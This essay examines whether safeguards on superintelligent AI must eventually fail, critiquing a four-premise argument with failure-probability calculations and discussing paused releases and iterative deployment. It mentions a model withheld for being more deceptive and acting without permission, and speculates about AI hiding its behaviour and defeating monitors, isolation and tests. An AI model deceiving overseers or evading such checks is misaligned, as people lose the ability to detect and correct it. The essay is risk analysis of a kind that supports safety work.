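Stopping a training run is usually safer than shutting down Ariane 5's measuring unit was, because nobody depends on the run from one second to the next. But a developer that pauses can lose its lead. thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond to OpenAI's caution by delaying its own most capable models, but advised against a formal commitment because of legal concerns. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard when continuing would be unacceptably risky. Such a promise would be easier to keep if every developer had to follow the same rule.

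Refusing to release a finished model is a separate decision. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and acted without asking permission. This is evidence that an internal review can stop a release, but it doesn't show how the company would decide if the test results were less clear or a competitor were about to overtake it.

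### The argument that every safeguard eventually fails

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, argue that no safeguard could make superintelligence permanently safe. A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than people. Their argument has four premises:

1. Every security system eventually fails.
2. The safeguards around a superintelligence are a kind of security system, because the superintelligence might work against them.
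3. A single failure could be catastrophic and leave people no chance to recover.
4. Safety therefore requires that the safeguards never fail.

They conclude that nobody can provide the required level of safety. At best, people will get a system that is probably safe, and confinement and other measures will only delay the problems.

To support the first premise, they point to picked locks, hacked computers and prison escapes. They also list AI failures from 1959 to 2016 and generalise that an AI system designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. But a list of failures does not show how often systems succeeded, and the number of failures could grow because people use more AI. The list ranges from a fatal car accident to a Go program losing one game.

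The premise, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer," is also difficult to test because no period without a failure could disprove it. It is more useful to ask how the risk changes over time.

If a safeguard has a constant 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Over an unlimited period, failure becomes practically certain. But if the yearly risk is 1% in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the yearly risks add up to 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on, which approaches 20%. The chance of ever failing is then about 1 − e^(−0.20), or 18%.

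| Period | Chance of failure with a constant 1% yearly risk | Chance of failure if the risk halves every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 50 years | 39% | 18% |
| 100 years | 63% | 18% |
| 500 years | 99% | 18% |

The first premise is therefore false as a general rule about probability. Failure is certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up without limit. Even then, failure can take so long that its certainty has no practical importance. If the risk in year *n* were 1% divided by *n*, failure would eventually be certain, but the chance that it had happened would take roughly 10³⁰ years to reach 50%.

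This does not make superintelligence safe. An 18% chance of catastrophe would be appalling, and more than half of that risk falls in the first ten years. To keep the total near 1% with the same rate of improvement, the yearly risk would have to start at about 0.05%.

The risk also might not fall. If each decade brought a more capable system that returned the yearly risk to 1%, the total over a century would again be 63%, and it would be higher if capabilities improved faster than safeguards. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker can make a serious case for caution with only the weaker claim that the risk may stay too high for too long.

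### Whether one failure would be final

The second premise is more plausible. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compare the problem to guaranteeing that a particular person is safe, which education, law and punishment have never achieved. Societies cope with dangerous people partly because others can usually stop them, but a system that could outwit everyone would be much harder to stop.

The third premise treats the failure of a safeguard and an irreversible catastrophe as one event. If a monitor misses a dangerous action, isolation may still block it, or the action may do limited damage. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker describe superintelligence as either under control or not. This would be reasonable if a superintelligence could defeat every safeguard at once. Its superior ability would then be a common cause of failure, and adding more safeguards of the same kind would help little.

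People can also learn from less capable systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways that tests run before its internal use had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment, in which developers introduce systems gradually and learn from their use.

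This is a good reply to the claim that developers get only one chance, as long as early failures are recoverable and resemble later ones. The 2026 incidents were recoverable, but none involved a superintelligence, so we cannot tell from them whether later failures will be similar. A more capable system might fail in a new way or hide its behaviour until people could no longer stop it. Robinson likewise argues that fixing problems as they appear will not work once AI systems act autonomously. Developers should therefore learn as much as possible before systems reach that point, and stop if their failures become harder to detect or contain.

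Ören and colleagues want people to identify the sources of AI failure and keep them under control, and the handbook's chapter on reliability cites a 2020 article on ten failures of AI. They do not claim that failure is inevitable. Because they discuss AI within simulation studies, where people can usually correct a study and run it again, they do not directly address unrecoverable failures.

The fourth premise depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Engineers do not require airliners to be free of risk, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker accept that a probably safe system is the best anyone could achieve. The acceptable probability of an irreversible catastrophe, however, would have to be extremely small. Butler and Finelli showed that testing alone cannot demonstrate such small probabilities even for flight controls, and a superintelligence might also try to defeat its tests.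 The argument is therefore stronger as a claim that developers cannot yet show a superintelligence to be safe enough than as a claim that it will cause a catastrophe.
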